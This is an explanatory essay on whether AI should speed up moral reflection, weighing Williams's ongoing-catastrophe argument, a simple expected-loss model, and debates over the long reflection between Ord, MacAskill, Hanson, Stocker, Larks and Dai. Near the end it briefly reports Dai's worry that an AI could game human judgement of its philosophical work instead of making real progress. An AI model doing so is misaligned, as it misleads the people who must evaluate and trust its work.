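# Speed versus quality in AI-accelerated human moral reflection

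## The choice between thinking longer and acting sooner

Moral reflection, the process by which people or societies examine and revise their views of what is right or valuable, has usually been slow. Societies have often held a view for generations before giving it up. Artificial intelligence (AI) may accelerate reflection by letting people do the same thinking in much less calendar time. Some people fear that a society reflecting this quickly would lock in a fashionable or badly tested conclusion. The long reflection, a proposal at the far end of this view, would have humanity think for a very long period, perhaps centuries or more, before making irreversible decisions about its future. Others reply that slow reflection mostly prolongs wrongs already under way.

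Each side is worried about a real mistake. A society can act on a poorly tested conclusion and do new harm while believing it is correcting an old one, or it can keep deliberating while people suffer under the practice in question. The cost of delay is the harm that continues, or the good that people forgo, while a moral question stays unsettled. The reversal cost is the time, effort and lasting damage involved in undoing a moral decision that proves wrong. Guarding against one mistake usually increases the risk of the other, since the old practice continues during every extra year of testing.

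### Why delay may cost more than it seems to

The harm done by delay is easy to underrate when nobody has noticed the wrong. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argued that our society is probably committing a grave wrong without recognising it, which he calls an ongoing moral catastrophe. For Williams, such a wrong must be serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult) and large in scale, and many members of the society must share responsibility for it.

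He has two arguments. The Inductive Worry starts from history. Just about every other society, he thinks, has had horrific moral blind spots, and many of the people who did the oppressing, invading and torturing sincerely believed that they were in the right. The Romans congratulated themselves on having given up human sacrifice, and went on crucifying people and keeping slaves. Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so if present values are the correct ones, his is the first generation to find them obvious. That could be true, but it would be a remarkable piece of luck. (He admits that he is no historian and that the survey is his own impression. He also assumes that there are moral facts to be wrong about, and a reader who denies this can stop him at the start.)

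The Disjunctive Worry is that there are many ways to fail morally. We could be wrong about who counts morally, what harms them, how harshly to punish, how much to redistribute, or what we owe to the foreign poor or to future people. Someone who is 95% confident on each of fifteen independent questions that current practice is not catastrophic should be only about 46% confident (0.95 to the power of 15) that none of the fifteen practices is catastrophic. Williams thinks this understates the risk, because the real list is longer and because some of the possible errors are mutually exclusive, which makes it more likely that at least one is real.

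Williams does not discuss dependence in the other direction. If one flaw in our outlook lay behind all fifteen errors, so that we made either all of them or none, the chance that something is badly wrong would drop to 5%. But the expected harm from delay would stay the same. If each error would victimise a million people a year, which is the scale he has in mind, the expected number of victims is 15 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 750,000 a year however the errors are correlated, because expected values add up.

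If anything like that is right, a year of delay does serious harm even in a society where nothing looks urgent. Williams concludes that finding and correcting our mistakes deserves sacrifices on the scale of a war. He is willing to consider more austere living to pay for science and education, and less privacy so that researchers can collect social data. He thinks hedging against each possible wrong separately won't work, because avoiding one often increases the risk of the opposite one. For example, a country may be fighting too many foreign wars, or it may be failing to rescue people it should.

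This argument for faster reflection supports faster reform only where the reflection has been good. Williams accepts that until a society recognises what it is doing wrong, its changes would be random and as likely to make things worse as better. His two worries also apply to the reformers. A generation that thinks quickly and acts at once is convinced, like earlier generations, that it has finally got things right, and he concedes that extreme measures taken for the sake of progress might need reversing later.

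His second recommendation, that societies stay flexible, addresses part of this difficulty. They should have savings to pay for transitions and use sunset clauses, under which a policy lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to keep it. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked further amendments on the matter. Williams thinks even slavery's defenders should have opposed it, since they might have been wrong.

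### Fads, overcorrection, drift and lock-in

A moral fad is a moral conclusion that spreads mainly through prestige or imitation and loses support once people properly test it. For example, the most admired people in a city might decide that giving money to beggars is wrong. Their admirers might adopt the view within a season, and almost everyone might abandon it once somebody finds out what happened to the beggars.

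An overcorrection is a reform that responds to a real wrong but goes further than the reasons for the reform justify. For example, a country that has punished violent offenders too lightly overcorrects if it then gives them much harsher sentences than they deserve.

Value drift is change in values that happens without good reasons, often without anyone noticing. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) describes a case that comes close. Japan largely did without firearms for over 200 years under a samurai-dominated order, but after 1853, under threat of Western colonisation, it adopted firearms and other Western customs that ran contrary to its elite's values. The Japanese almost certainly noticed the change, but the threat that gave them a reason to buy guns was not a reason to think their old values were mistaken.

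Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later correction is impossible or very unlikely. For example, a world government could use AI surveillance to find and suppress every opponent of its creed for as long as it lasted. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Value lock-in* uses the term more strictly, for a state in which nobody can any longer alter the values that determine the long-term future. Lock-in doesn't strictly require a tyrant. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, mention technology that perpetuates a powerful group's values, but also groups that get stuck in a poor equilibrium. The philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which is easy to shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls the underlying claims contentious, including the claim that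 history shows early plasticity followed by rigidity.

Fads and overcorrections are mostly dangers of haste, but waiting does not protect against drift. A society that sets aside fifty years to think will go on competing, trading and arming itself throughout, and by the end its people may have acquired different values for reasons unrelated to the thinking. Lock-in, the fourth danger, can make any of the other three permanent.

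### The trade-off in numbers

A small model shows how the two mistakes pull against each other. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Expected loss = hT + p[rL + (1 − r)C]

Here h is the harm done in each year of waiting and T is the number of years waited, so the total harm from delay is hT. The chance that the conclusion is wrong is p. If it is wrong, there is a chance r that nobody can undo the error, which results in a loss of L. Otherwise the society can reverse the error, at a loss of C.

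Let h = 1, L = 1000 and C = 20. Suppose fifty years of reflection reduce the chance of error to 0.1, while one hurried year leaves it at 0.3. Suppose also that AI could reduce it to 0.1 in one year.

| Path | Years waited (T) | Chance of error (p) | Loss if r = 0.5 | Loss if r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50 | 0.1 | 101 | 56.9 |
| Hurried | 1 | 0.3 | 154 | 21.7 |
| AI-assisted, same quality | 1 | 0.1 | 52 | 7.9 |

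The slow path is better when r, the share of errors that are irreversible, is one half, but the hurried path is much better when r is only one in twenty. The two are equally good when r is about 0.23. The answer also depends on h, the harm done in the meantime. If r stays at 0.5 but h rises a little above 2, the hurried path becomes better. So a reader who sets h high because Williams has persuaded them can disagree with a reader who sets r or L high because they fear lock-in, without either making a mistake in reasoning.

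In the model, the harm h stops as soon as society acts, which is a large simplification. Real reforms take time to enforce. Worse, a society that acts on a wrong conclusion may leave the original harm in place and add a new one. Because the hurried path ends in error three times as often, the simplification makes it look better than it should.

The AI-assisted row beats both of the others at either value of r. The dispute is about whether anyone could actually have that row.

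### Thinking time and calendar time

Thinking time is the amount of reasoning people do, and calendar time is the days and years that pass while they do it. In the table, AI cuts T from fifty years to one but leaves p, the chance of error, at the value it would have after fifty years. This is only possible if the chance of error depends on thinking time alone. If some of the improvement comes from events that take years to happen, thinking faster will not produce that part.

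The best reason to think that moral progress takes calendar time, however fast the thinking, comes from Elizabeth Anderson's work on slavery. Anderson (2015) found that traditional philosophical arguments, including the Golden Rule, were largely ineffective in the American abolitionist movement against moral biases rooted in racism and inequality. On her account, moral progress requires both correcting bias and "experiments in living", which are actual trials of a different way of arranging society. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, applies this to the aftermath of emancipation. Haiti, Jamaica, the United States and every other post-slavery society had to try out some system of free labour, and the freed people's disputes over its terms were critical in shaping how everyone understood it. She argues that systematic biases are more likely to be corrected when all the affected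 parties help to set up and interpret the trial. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted the results by reasoning alone, since the freed people had not yet made their objections.

Some consequences also take time to appear. Buchanan and Powell, in *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress*, allow that dropping an old norm can look like progress until the full long-term effects are known. They consider the norm against unmarried women having children, which is perhaps defensible, all things considered, in an unjust society that gives poor unmarried mothers little support.

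A careful reasoner can anticipate many of the replies opponents would make to a reform, and AI could presumably anticipate more. But people who stand to lose from the reform know things about their own lives that its supporters don't, and they have a stronger motive than any hired critic to look for its faults. New generations never had to defend the old practice, which removes one source of bias. Still, their acceptance of the new view is weak evidence for it, because people tend to find the norms they grow up under natural, whether those norms are good or bad.

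The other side can point out that much of the time past moral changes took was probably not spent reflecting. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) found no good evidence for the popular idea that moral progress happens because many people reason their way to better beliefs. In one experiment on trolley dilemmas (where an action saves five people but kills one), changing the order of the cases moved ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Some philosophers take such shifts as a sign that people are reasoning about consistency. Rehren and Blunden doubt this, and note that the effect would be small anyway compared with a change from accepting slavery to condemning it. In a systematic review, Rehren found that most experiments encouraging or inhibiting reflection had no significant effect on moral judgement. Small effects might add up over years, but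 Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has followed the same people to check.

Almost 80% of the published studies in Rehren's review used trolley-type sacrificial dilemmas, which may reveal little about how people change their minds on equality or exclusion. An argument can also persuade people without being sound, so the experiments are better evidence about how fast a society will move than about p. But they do weaken the assumption that fifty years of moral change amount to fifty years of testing. Perhaps a few people reason their way to a new view early on and the rest adopt it later through prestige, legal pressure or conformity, a possibility that Rehren and Blunden treat separately, as reasoning having only an indirect effect. In that case, most of the wait is time for the conclusion to spread, and waiting longer would have added to hT without making the conclusion any more likely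 to be correct.

When irreversible errors are common, the AI-assisted path is worth taking only if enough of the improvement comes from thinking time. If thinking time accounts for half of the model's fall in p from 0.3 to 0.1, one AI-assisted year yields p = 0.2, and the loss at r = 0.5 is 103, against 101 for the slow path. AI would therefore have to supply slightly more than half of the improvement that fifty years supply to beat waiting. At r = 0.05, the same year gives a loss of 14.8, far below the slow path's 56.9, so the share due to thinking time hardly matters.

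Another way to get calendar time is to act first and test the decision over the following years, as with Williams's sunset clauses and Anderson's experiments in living. This only works while the decision can still be undone. Clarke and Whittlestone make the related point that the effects of speeding up moral progress may "wash out" in the long run, but could last if the progress comes before irreversible decisions that depend on it.

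### Judging past changes without relying on hindsight

It is hard to use history to test whether slow reflection produces better conclusions, because it is hard to tell which conclusions were better. We approve of the changes that led to our own views, and would do so whatever those views were. Yudkowsky's *Whither Moral Progress?* compares this to charting the differences between past and present and noticing that the difference has steadily decreased, as it must whichever way values have moved. Karnofsky's *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* reports the same complaint from readers, who said that calling the acceptance of homosexuality progress was circular because it judged the past by today's standards. Karnofsky replies that he means changes that improve values, for instance through better knowledge and reasoning, and not whatever changes happen to occur. That distinction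 is fair, but it does not tell us which past changes were improvements.

Many philosophers start instead from cases that nearly everyone accepts, such as the abolition of slavery. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), in *Moral progress*, record the objection that this takes the status quo for granted and may reinforce it. Agreement is some evidence, as the Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress?* (2021) argues, but it may not extend far beyond such cases. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 94% of respondents in Sweden and 7% in Nigeria thought that society should accept homosexuality. The post describes the philosopher Nicholas Smyth's alternative, which is to look at the conditions in which people formed a view. Security, education and contact with fellow citizens help people get mathematics and science right, so perhaps they help with morality too. How convincing this is depends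 on how closely one thinks moral knowledge resembles mathematical and scientific knowledge.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, likewise recommends evaluating the process of change. When learning or discovery brings a change about, she argues, we have some reason to believe that the outcome is progress, and we need not assume our preferred answer to say so. Four questions put this into practice, and they correspond to the terms of the model:

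- How long did the reflection take? (T)
- What harm continued meanwhile? (h)
- What tested the conclusion before and after people acted on it? (p)
- How hard was the result to undo? (r, L and C)

None of these questions is about whether we now agree with the result. The question about harm still requires some moral judgement, since somebody has to decide what counts as harm. It is safest to begin with death, injury, confinement and the breaking up of families, because research described by the Blog of the APA finds that care for family and a wish for security are among the values widely shared across cultures. As for the question about tests, a popular vote or a court's approval counts for little if those who stood to suffer had no say in it, and a trial tests a conclusion only if a bad result would have led people to change course.

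## The long reflection: a proposal to think for centuries before irreversible decisions

MacAskill set out the long reflection in interviews in 2018, collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020). Like Williams, he starts from the moral blind spots of the past. His example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and took morality seriously but still defended slavery. MacAskill wants humanity to work out what is valuable before making choices that would make our own mistakes permanent, such as settling other star systems or committing to one design for civilisation.

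The philosopher Toby Ord gave the idea a central place in his book *The Precipice*. *The Long Reflection* (Ord, 2020), an extract from the book, starts from the decline of persecution over the centuries and the injustices that continue, including those done to billions of animals in the meat industry. Ord's strategy has three phases: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential (quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security*). Existential security is a state in which existential risk, the risk of extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, is low and stays low.

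Security has to come first because small risks accumulate over a long wait. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe each year, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years of reflection.

### What would stop, what would carry on, and for how long

Ord has since been more specific about what would stop, in a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), a post by Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical problems that AI raises. The pause would cover only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and the spread of humanity through the galaxy. People would delay each of these until they were sure its risk was low, had found a safer version, or had concluded that the risk was unavoidable.

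The rest of life would continue during the long reflection. Ord expects moral progress to come from the same messy mixture of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion that he credits with dramatic improvements over thousands of years. Meanwhile, scientists would study what is physically achievable and what the trade-offs are. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill adds social experiments. He wants a diversity of cultures and fairly free migration, since people who leave one society for another provide some evidence about which is better. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power.

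In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, the economist Hanson (2021) quotes proposed lengths for the long reflection ranging from "centuries (or more)" (Ord) to perhaps a million years (MacAskill). In another interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. Ord now says that thousands of years would be ideal.

Nobody has a firm rule for ending the long reflection. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with plenty of time would converge on an answer, and if they didn't, he would begin to doubt that there was a fact to find. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, already doubts it. Like the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he thinks values can each be worth choosing and still be incompatible, and he points out that people have not reconciled the classical ideal of the state with Christian morality in two thousand years. MacAskill's fallback is compromise.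 Part of civilisation might pursue art and flourishing while other parts pursue pure bliss, since the universe is large enough to share. For Ord, the pause could end gradually, as people finish assessing each technology and adopt the ones worth having.

It is also unclear whether the reflection would come before or after superintelligence. Ord pictured it coming before, and believes that MacAskill did too. But in 2018 MacAskill described a future in which humanity is far more intelligent than we are and has AI agents that do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create informative new experiences. People would keep the final judgement about right and wrong, at least for a long time, because he thought it reckless just to tell a clever AI to work out what is right and do it. In Ord's version, the pause would have to begin before anyone builds superintelligence, so there may be very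 little time to prepare for it.

### Why ten thousand years can look cheap

The case for waiting so long depends on how many lives the future could hold. The best-known figures come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost to delay. It takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could live there at once. With lives of about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes more than 10¹³ potential lives. The loss would be far larger if minds could run on computers. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each second of delay would forgo roughly 10²⁹ lives.

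Bostrom argued that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should prioritise reducing existential risk over reaching the stars sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades, so whether humanity ever reaches the stars matters far more than when. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

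He doesn't show the working, but a simple version reproduces the figure. Let N be the number of years a good future would last, q the chance of getting it, and d the delay. A delay that buys one extra percentage point breaks even when

(q + 0.01)(N − d) = qN, so d = 0.01N / (q + 0.01).

If N is a billion years and q starts at 0.99, then d is ten million years. If q starts at 0.5, d is almost twenty million years, because humanity loses less by delaying when it might not have had the future anyway.

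Bostrom was arguing for safety and does not discuss a period of moral philosophy. His argument extends to the long reflection only if a badly chosen future can also be an existential catastrophe. His definition allows this, since it covers anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. Reflecting for 10,000 years would use up one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future. On this reading, the wait is worthwhile if it raises the expected value of the future by more than that fraction, even though it forgoes about 3 × 10²⁴ potential lives on Bostrom's lower estimate. MacAskill compares the long reflection to a person taking a few minutes to think before choosing a career.

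The same arithmetic makes it very important that the wait itself is safe. If staying on one planet adds an existential risk of one in a billion per year, then over 10,000 years that risk reduces the expected value of the future by as much as the delay does. If the added risk is one in a million per year, the loss is a thousand times as large, and reflection would have to improve the expected future by about 1% to make up for it. Waiting may still be worthwhile, but the expected loss is much larger than the billion-year comparison suggests.

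### The cost to those alive now

Someone who gives most weight to people and animals suffering now will not count the billion years that way. Bostrom considers a related view, on which we owe moral concern to people who exist or will exist, and it is no loss if other possible people never do. Extinction would then be bad mainly because it would cut perhaps forty years from the life of each of the six billion people alive in 2003. That would be a huge disaster, but he puts it in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease.

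The view also changes the value of speed. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to say there is less than about a 1% chance that some people now alive will survive to enjoy a future among the stars. If they would benefit astronomically from it, then each of them who dies of old age during the wait loses a chance at that benefit. Someone who holds this view has to weigh deaths from delay against deaths in a catastrophe, and will not accept ten million years of delay to make a catastrophe one percentage point less likely.

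Williams's illustrative figure is 750,000 expected victims a year, which would total 7.5 billion if a society failed to notice its wrongs for 10,000 years. That total is far too pessimistic as a forecast, since people spending 10,000 years looking for moral mistakes should find some of them early. The proposal also lets them act on what they find, provided the action is reversible. A society could shut its factory farms in the first year of a long reflection and reopen them if the argument for closing them turned out to be bad. MacAskill expected humanity to have dealt with poverty and other especially bad problems before the reflection began.

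How much people now alive would lose depends mostly on what the pause covers. If it covers only settling the galaxy, few of them lose anything. If it covers superintelligence, as Ord intends, they lose whatever medical and economic gains superintelligence would have brought. Stocker thinks it would also have to cover large extensions of the human lifespan, which for many people would be the most painful loss.

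People whose main concern is preventing future suffering have a different complaint. One argument for the long reflection is that it preserves option value (the benefit of being able to choose later, when one knows more). If our descendants discover that spreading through space would do more harm than good, they can stay at home. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes at length, replies that wise and careful descendants are the people least likely to create terrible futures. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events passed a point of no return and compassionate people lost control. Making sure that somebody survives to reflect does little about those cases. Gloor still gives option value some weight, partly because later generations will know more. But his point counts against putting all of today's effort into survival and leaving every question about suffering for later.

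### Whether anyone could keep the pause in place

Hanson argues that irreversible change is common. Many small choices move in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be enormously difficult to reverse. A language can die out this way, with each family deciding only how to bring up its own children. Stopping all such change for centuries would take global coordination far more intrusive than preventing nuclear war or pandemics would. Hanson thinks it would deserve the name "world government". He also fears that people would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, causing the value lock-in that the reflection was meant to prevent.

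Ord calls this a straw man, saying that neither he nor MacAskill has proposed banning all new technologies and choices until the reflection ends. This is a good answer to the charge of total control, because inspecting a few laboratories and launch sites is much less intrusive than supervising the whole of culture. But a narrower pause lets values keep drifting as ordinary change continues. A broad pause would protect better against drift but require more coercion, so defenders of the long reflection have to decide how much coercion to accept for that protection.

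MacAskill's book goes further towards control than Ord's comment. It suggests that international norms or laws might stop any single country from becoming too populous, so that no culture could conquer the others. Enforcing such a limit without coercion seems difficult.

Even a narrow pause would give some groups a reason to cheat. In Stocker's example, the first group to explore the galaxy may gain so much that breaking the pause is in its interest, whatever the risk to everyone else. Other groups expect this and see less reason to hold back, so the pause collapses. He compares this incentive with the Allies' reasons for building nuclear weapons before the Axis powers could. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could maintain the pause, and that about 500 generations would have to make sacrifices for people more distant from them in time than the pyramid builders are from us.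 This probably overstates the problem. Rival states sometimes keep agreements that each could gain by breaking, when they can detect and punish violations. But they would have to keep this one for far longer than any treaty has lasted, and a single successful violation might end it.

Hanson and his critics also disagree about how bad the alternative would be. His book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy of emulated human brains, which many readers find horrifying. He told one of them that this future contains a great deal he values, probably more than today's world does. He also prefers it, even without constraints, to a long reflection that never ends. Someone who finds his future bleak could accept his argument about coercion and still think the reflection worthwhile.

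### Whether a paused society would think well

*Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) includes a 2022 critique by Larks, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. Larks examined a version of the long reflection in which economic growth more or less stops. Larks admits that the proposal may not require this, but says future generations might well read it that way.

Such a society might lose contact with the things that correct bad reasoning. A tribe that loses touch with reality stops hunting effectively, and a firm that misjudges its customers loses money. If humanity removed most of these pressures, ideas could still spread because they are enjoyable to believe, signal something attractive, or make outcasts of doubters. Moral fads would spread more easily. Without growth, people could gain mainly at one another's expense, so they would have reason to turn moral argument into propaganda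 for a larger share. Larks believes universities, for example, have become more ideological than private businesses because they have no profit and loss to correct them.

The universities are weak evidence, since they differ from businesses in many other ways. Profit is also a doubtful test of moral beliefs, since it shows whether customers will pay, and slave plantations made money for generations. Larks's better argument is that engineering and trade train people to follow a chain of reasoning and take criticism, and that people carry those habits into ethics. Some surely do, but Larks doesn't show that the effect is large. Ord's narrower pause would leave engineering and trade in place anyway.

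Migration would provide some outside check, as MacAskill hopes. But Larks replies that a society may attract migrants by living off its neighbours, and a cap on population would stop people from moving to the places they liked best.

Stocker has a related doubt about philosophy done at leisure. If living in a slave society explains the worst parts of Aristotle's *Politics*, the pressures of Greek life may also explain some of the best parts. The philosophers of a long reflection would also be influenced by their society. If their ancestors had reached safety by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, they might be as reluctant to condemn that as Aristotle was to condemn slavery.

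Gloor observes that people often become dedicated altruists out of a sort of desperation about the state of the world. If society had dealt with its emergencies before the long reflection began, the people reflecting might form different moral identities from people who had lived among urgent problems. He regards this effect as neither good nor bad in itself. But it makes it harder to see the long reflection as a continuation of our own thinking, because the people doing it would have had very different lives.

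### Whether safety can come before reflection

Ord proposes that humanity make itself safe first and then decide what it wants. Stocker's main objection is that becoming safe requires some of the decisions that people were supposed to postpone. For example, eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and either would be very hard to undo. MacAskill also imagines that people may have enhanced their own intelligence by the time of the long reflection, although whether to alter human nature is one of the main questions it would have to consider.

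The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* says it may be a mistake to treat reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open as two stages with one taking priority, since the two goals constantly conflict. Aldred's list of critics also includes Magnus Vinding, a writer on the ethics of suffering, for a 2022 discussion of the long reflection and the division of labour. Aldred also quotes the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who doubts that the reflection is a distinct phase. He thinks it might continue into the far future, with people taking up new and perhaps local questions as they arise.

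Ord accepts that the neat order is a simplification but still thinks it roughly right, arguing that people should put out the fires and build fire defences before they settle down to think. That seems fair where the defences are cheap and reversible, as a better system for detecting new diseases would be, but much less convincing for a world government. If people can reach safety only by making choices that large, they will have to do much of their moral thinking early and under pressure, and the long reflection could then protect only the options that were left.

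### Flaws that more time may not fix

Dai thinks the name "long reflection" misdescribes the problem, because it suggests that people just need more time to think. He lists several human flaws that he expects to be hard to fix even with help from AI. People have no workable moral theory. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad. Much of what they want is status or power, which one person can gain only at another's expense, and flattery or a plausible argument can easily mislead them. He thinks it would be unsafe to build powerful AI that faithfully serves people with these flaws, however long they had reflected.

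One of his examples is FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had given money to effective altruist causes. A commenter objects that FTX looks more like fraud and bad incentives than philosophical overconfidence, and argues that the real bottleneck is the political problem of large-scale coordination.

Dai's remedy, which he calls the Long Self-Correction, is also a very long process that may fail. He bases his hope on the progress humans have somehow made on these flaws over the centuries. Ord replied that he would endorse both ideas and sees them as parts of the same thing. The two still disagree about the order of events. Dai thinks humanity cannot be secure until it has largely corrected itself, because flawed people might steer the process somewhere bad or end it early out of collective overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice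 and avoid them, especially if nobody sets up a formal structure that could be wrong from the start.

Ord's evidence is roughly three thousand years of moral progress, often made in very difficult conditions and without any plan. It is encouraging, but for nearly all of that time nobody had the power to make a moral mistake permanent for the whole world. The record shows that people can recover from errors while recovery is possible, but it provides little evidence about whether they can recognise an irreversible mistake before making it.

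More thinking may also fail to lead everyone to the same conclusions. Another commenter under Dai's post argues that the result could depend on the order in which people learn things, because each thing they learn affects how they understand the next. Someone who reads Western philosophy before Eastern might reach a different view from someone who reads Eastern first. The commenter advises against pursuing any one set of values too hard and recommends starting with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty.

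### Does each extra year add less than the one before?

MacAskill and Dai have argued about the value of extra time in comments under one of MacAskill's essays on effective altruism. They disagreed about a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software very quickly without needing more hardware. MacAskill favours slowing it down, but he thinks the value of a slowdown grows no faster than the logarithm of the explosion's length, so each doubling adds at most as much as the one before. Extending it from six months to a year would then be worth at least as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier. He argues that most research has diminishing returns and that the gains are limited, since a problem can at best be completely solved. He also thinks short pauses are especially useful because they keep people from being taken by surprise.

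MacAskill didn't apply the curve to the long reflection. If one does, and the curve is logarithmic, extending the reflection from 100 years to 10,000 would add only as much as extending it from one year to 100, because both are hundredfold increases. Someone who counts the wait as one part in 100,000 of the future may still want all 10,000 years, but someone who counts the victims of each year of delay would stop much sooner.

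Dai gives three reasons to expect increasing returns, at least for a while. One is that humanity may have to solve several problems, where failing at any one of them would lose most of the future's value. He compares the function f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) with its fourth power. If x is the number of years and f is the chance of solving one problem, f⁴ is the chance of solving four independent ones.

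| Extra years (x) | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four | Gain in the last ten years, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 | – |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

With one problem, returns diminish from the start. With four, each year adds more than the last for the first ten years and less after that. With ten, the turning point would come at about twenty-three years. So Dai's example supports pauses of decades much better than pauses of millennia. It also depends on the problems being fairly independent. If one breakthrough would solve all of them, the chance of success is f, and returns never increase.

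His second reason is that people might enhance human intelligence during a pause, and each enhanced generation, as it grew up, could greatly speed up the work. His third is that humanity might at some point understand enough to make a nearly optimal decision about AI, such as keeping development on hold until the overall risk was acceptable. The last bit of effort before that threshold would be worth an enormous amount. Both are possible, but neither has a known date, and a threshold helps only if the pause lasts long enough to reach it. Dai adds that his case for a pause of decades doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, because he thinks some of the risks probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level in less time.

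MacAskill would also train AI systems to work on these problems sooner than they otherwise would, so that more thinking gets done in the same months. Dai fears this could backfire badly. People can check an AI's philosophical progress only with their own judgement, and it may be easier for an AI to game that judgement than to make real progress.

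## Doing the same reflection in years or weeks with AI

Estimates of how long humanity would need to reflect have fallen from millennia to years. In *Long Reflection Reading List*, Aldred mentions private discussions of a reflection that might last just weeks. The participants expected very fast AIs to do most of the thinking, so they considered clock time a poor measure of how much reflection had happened.

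Some people now use the term "deep reflection" for a period of careful moral thinking before humanity makes choices on a cosmic scale. AI would do so much of the thinking that the period could be short. In *For A Deep Reflection*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests that AI-assisted reflection might eventually make much more progress in a few years than humans could in a thousand.

He relies on work by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for explosive AI progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought's researchers estimate that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If present trends last until AI systems collectively match that effort, the researchers expect AI's contribution to keep growing at least 25-fold a year. They get this figure by multiplying two yearly trends. The computing power available for running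 models grows about 2.5-fold, and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold.

A short calculation shows how growth like this would turn millennia into years. Let one unit be all the research that humans now do in a year, and suppose AI effort starts at one unit a year and grows 25-fold annually. After T years the AIs have done

(25^T − 1) / ln 25

units of work. That comes to 1,000 units in about two and a half years, and 10,000 units in a little over three. To fit 10,000 units into four weeks, AIs would have to work at 130,000 times the present human rate. On this trend they would reach that rate less than four years after drawing level with humans.

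The calculation measures effort, which may not produce progress at a constant rate. If returns are logarithmic, as MacAskill suggested for slowdowns in AI, each further unit of effort adds less progress than the one before. The trend could also break, because the researchers expect the largest training runs to reach limits on electrical power, probably within a decade.

### A century of change in ten years

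To illustrate such a pace, Forethought's researchers imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The Second World War would last about seven months. The United States would begin the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and drop an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, would last 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

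The researchers argue that technology would speed up much more than people would. If both sped up equally, the faster pace wouldn't matter, because Kennedy would also think ten times faster. To illustrate the difference, the researchers also imagine the century's technology arriving at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it.

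Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". He was judging something that never happened. A president with good AI advisers might get through thirteen days of analysis in one. But the Americans spent some of those thirteen days waiting for replies from Moscow, and better analysis would not have made the replies come sooner.

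The researchers expect research to accelerate most in fields that people can advance by reasoning or simulation alone, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Human brains would still run at their usual speed, and many institutions would keep their fixed schedules. If a century's worth of change happened in a decade, a parliament elected for four years would sit through forty years' worth of change.

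### Which parts of moral reflection AI can shorten

Moral philosophy looks more like mathematics than drug development, but a society reflecting on a moral question does more than philosophy. Suppose a country is considering whether to stop imprisoning people for non-violent crimes.

AI could greatly shorten the search for arguments. In an afternoon it might collect what lawyers, philosophers and religious thinkers of every tradition have written about punishment, and devise new arguments and replies to them. The main reason to expect this, which Bentham's Bulldog gives in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is that philosophy is mostly a priori, so progress in it doesn't have to wait for experiments.

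A reader of his post on deep reflection sees a danger in that independence. The more steps of reasoning people take before checking their conclusion against the world, the more likely they are to have made a serious mistake. If each step is 99% reliable, a chain of a hundred independent steps is sound only about 37% of the time. AI can recheck each step many times, which should catch slips but helps much less with a false assumption that every checker shares.

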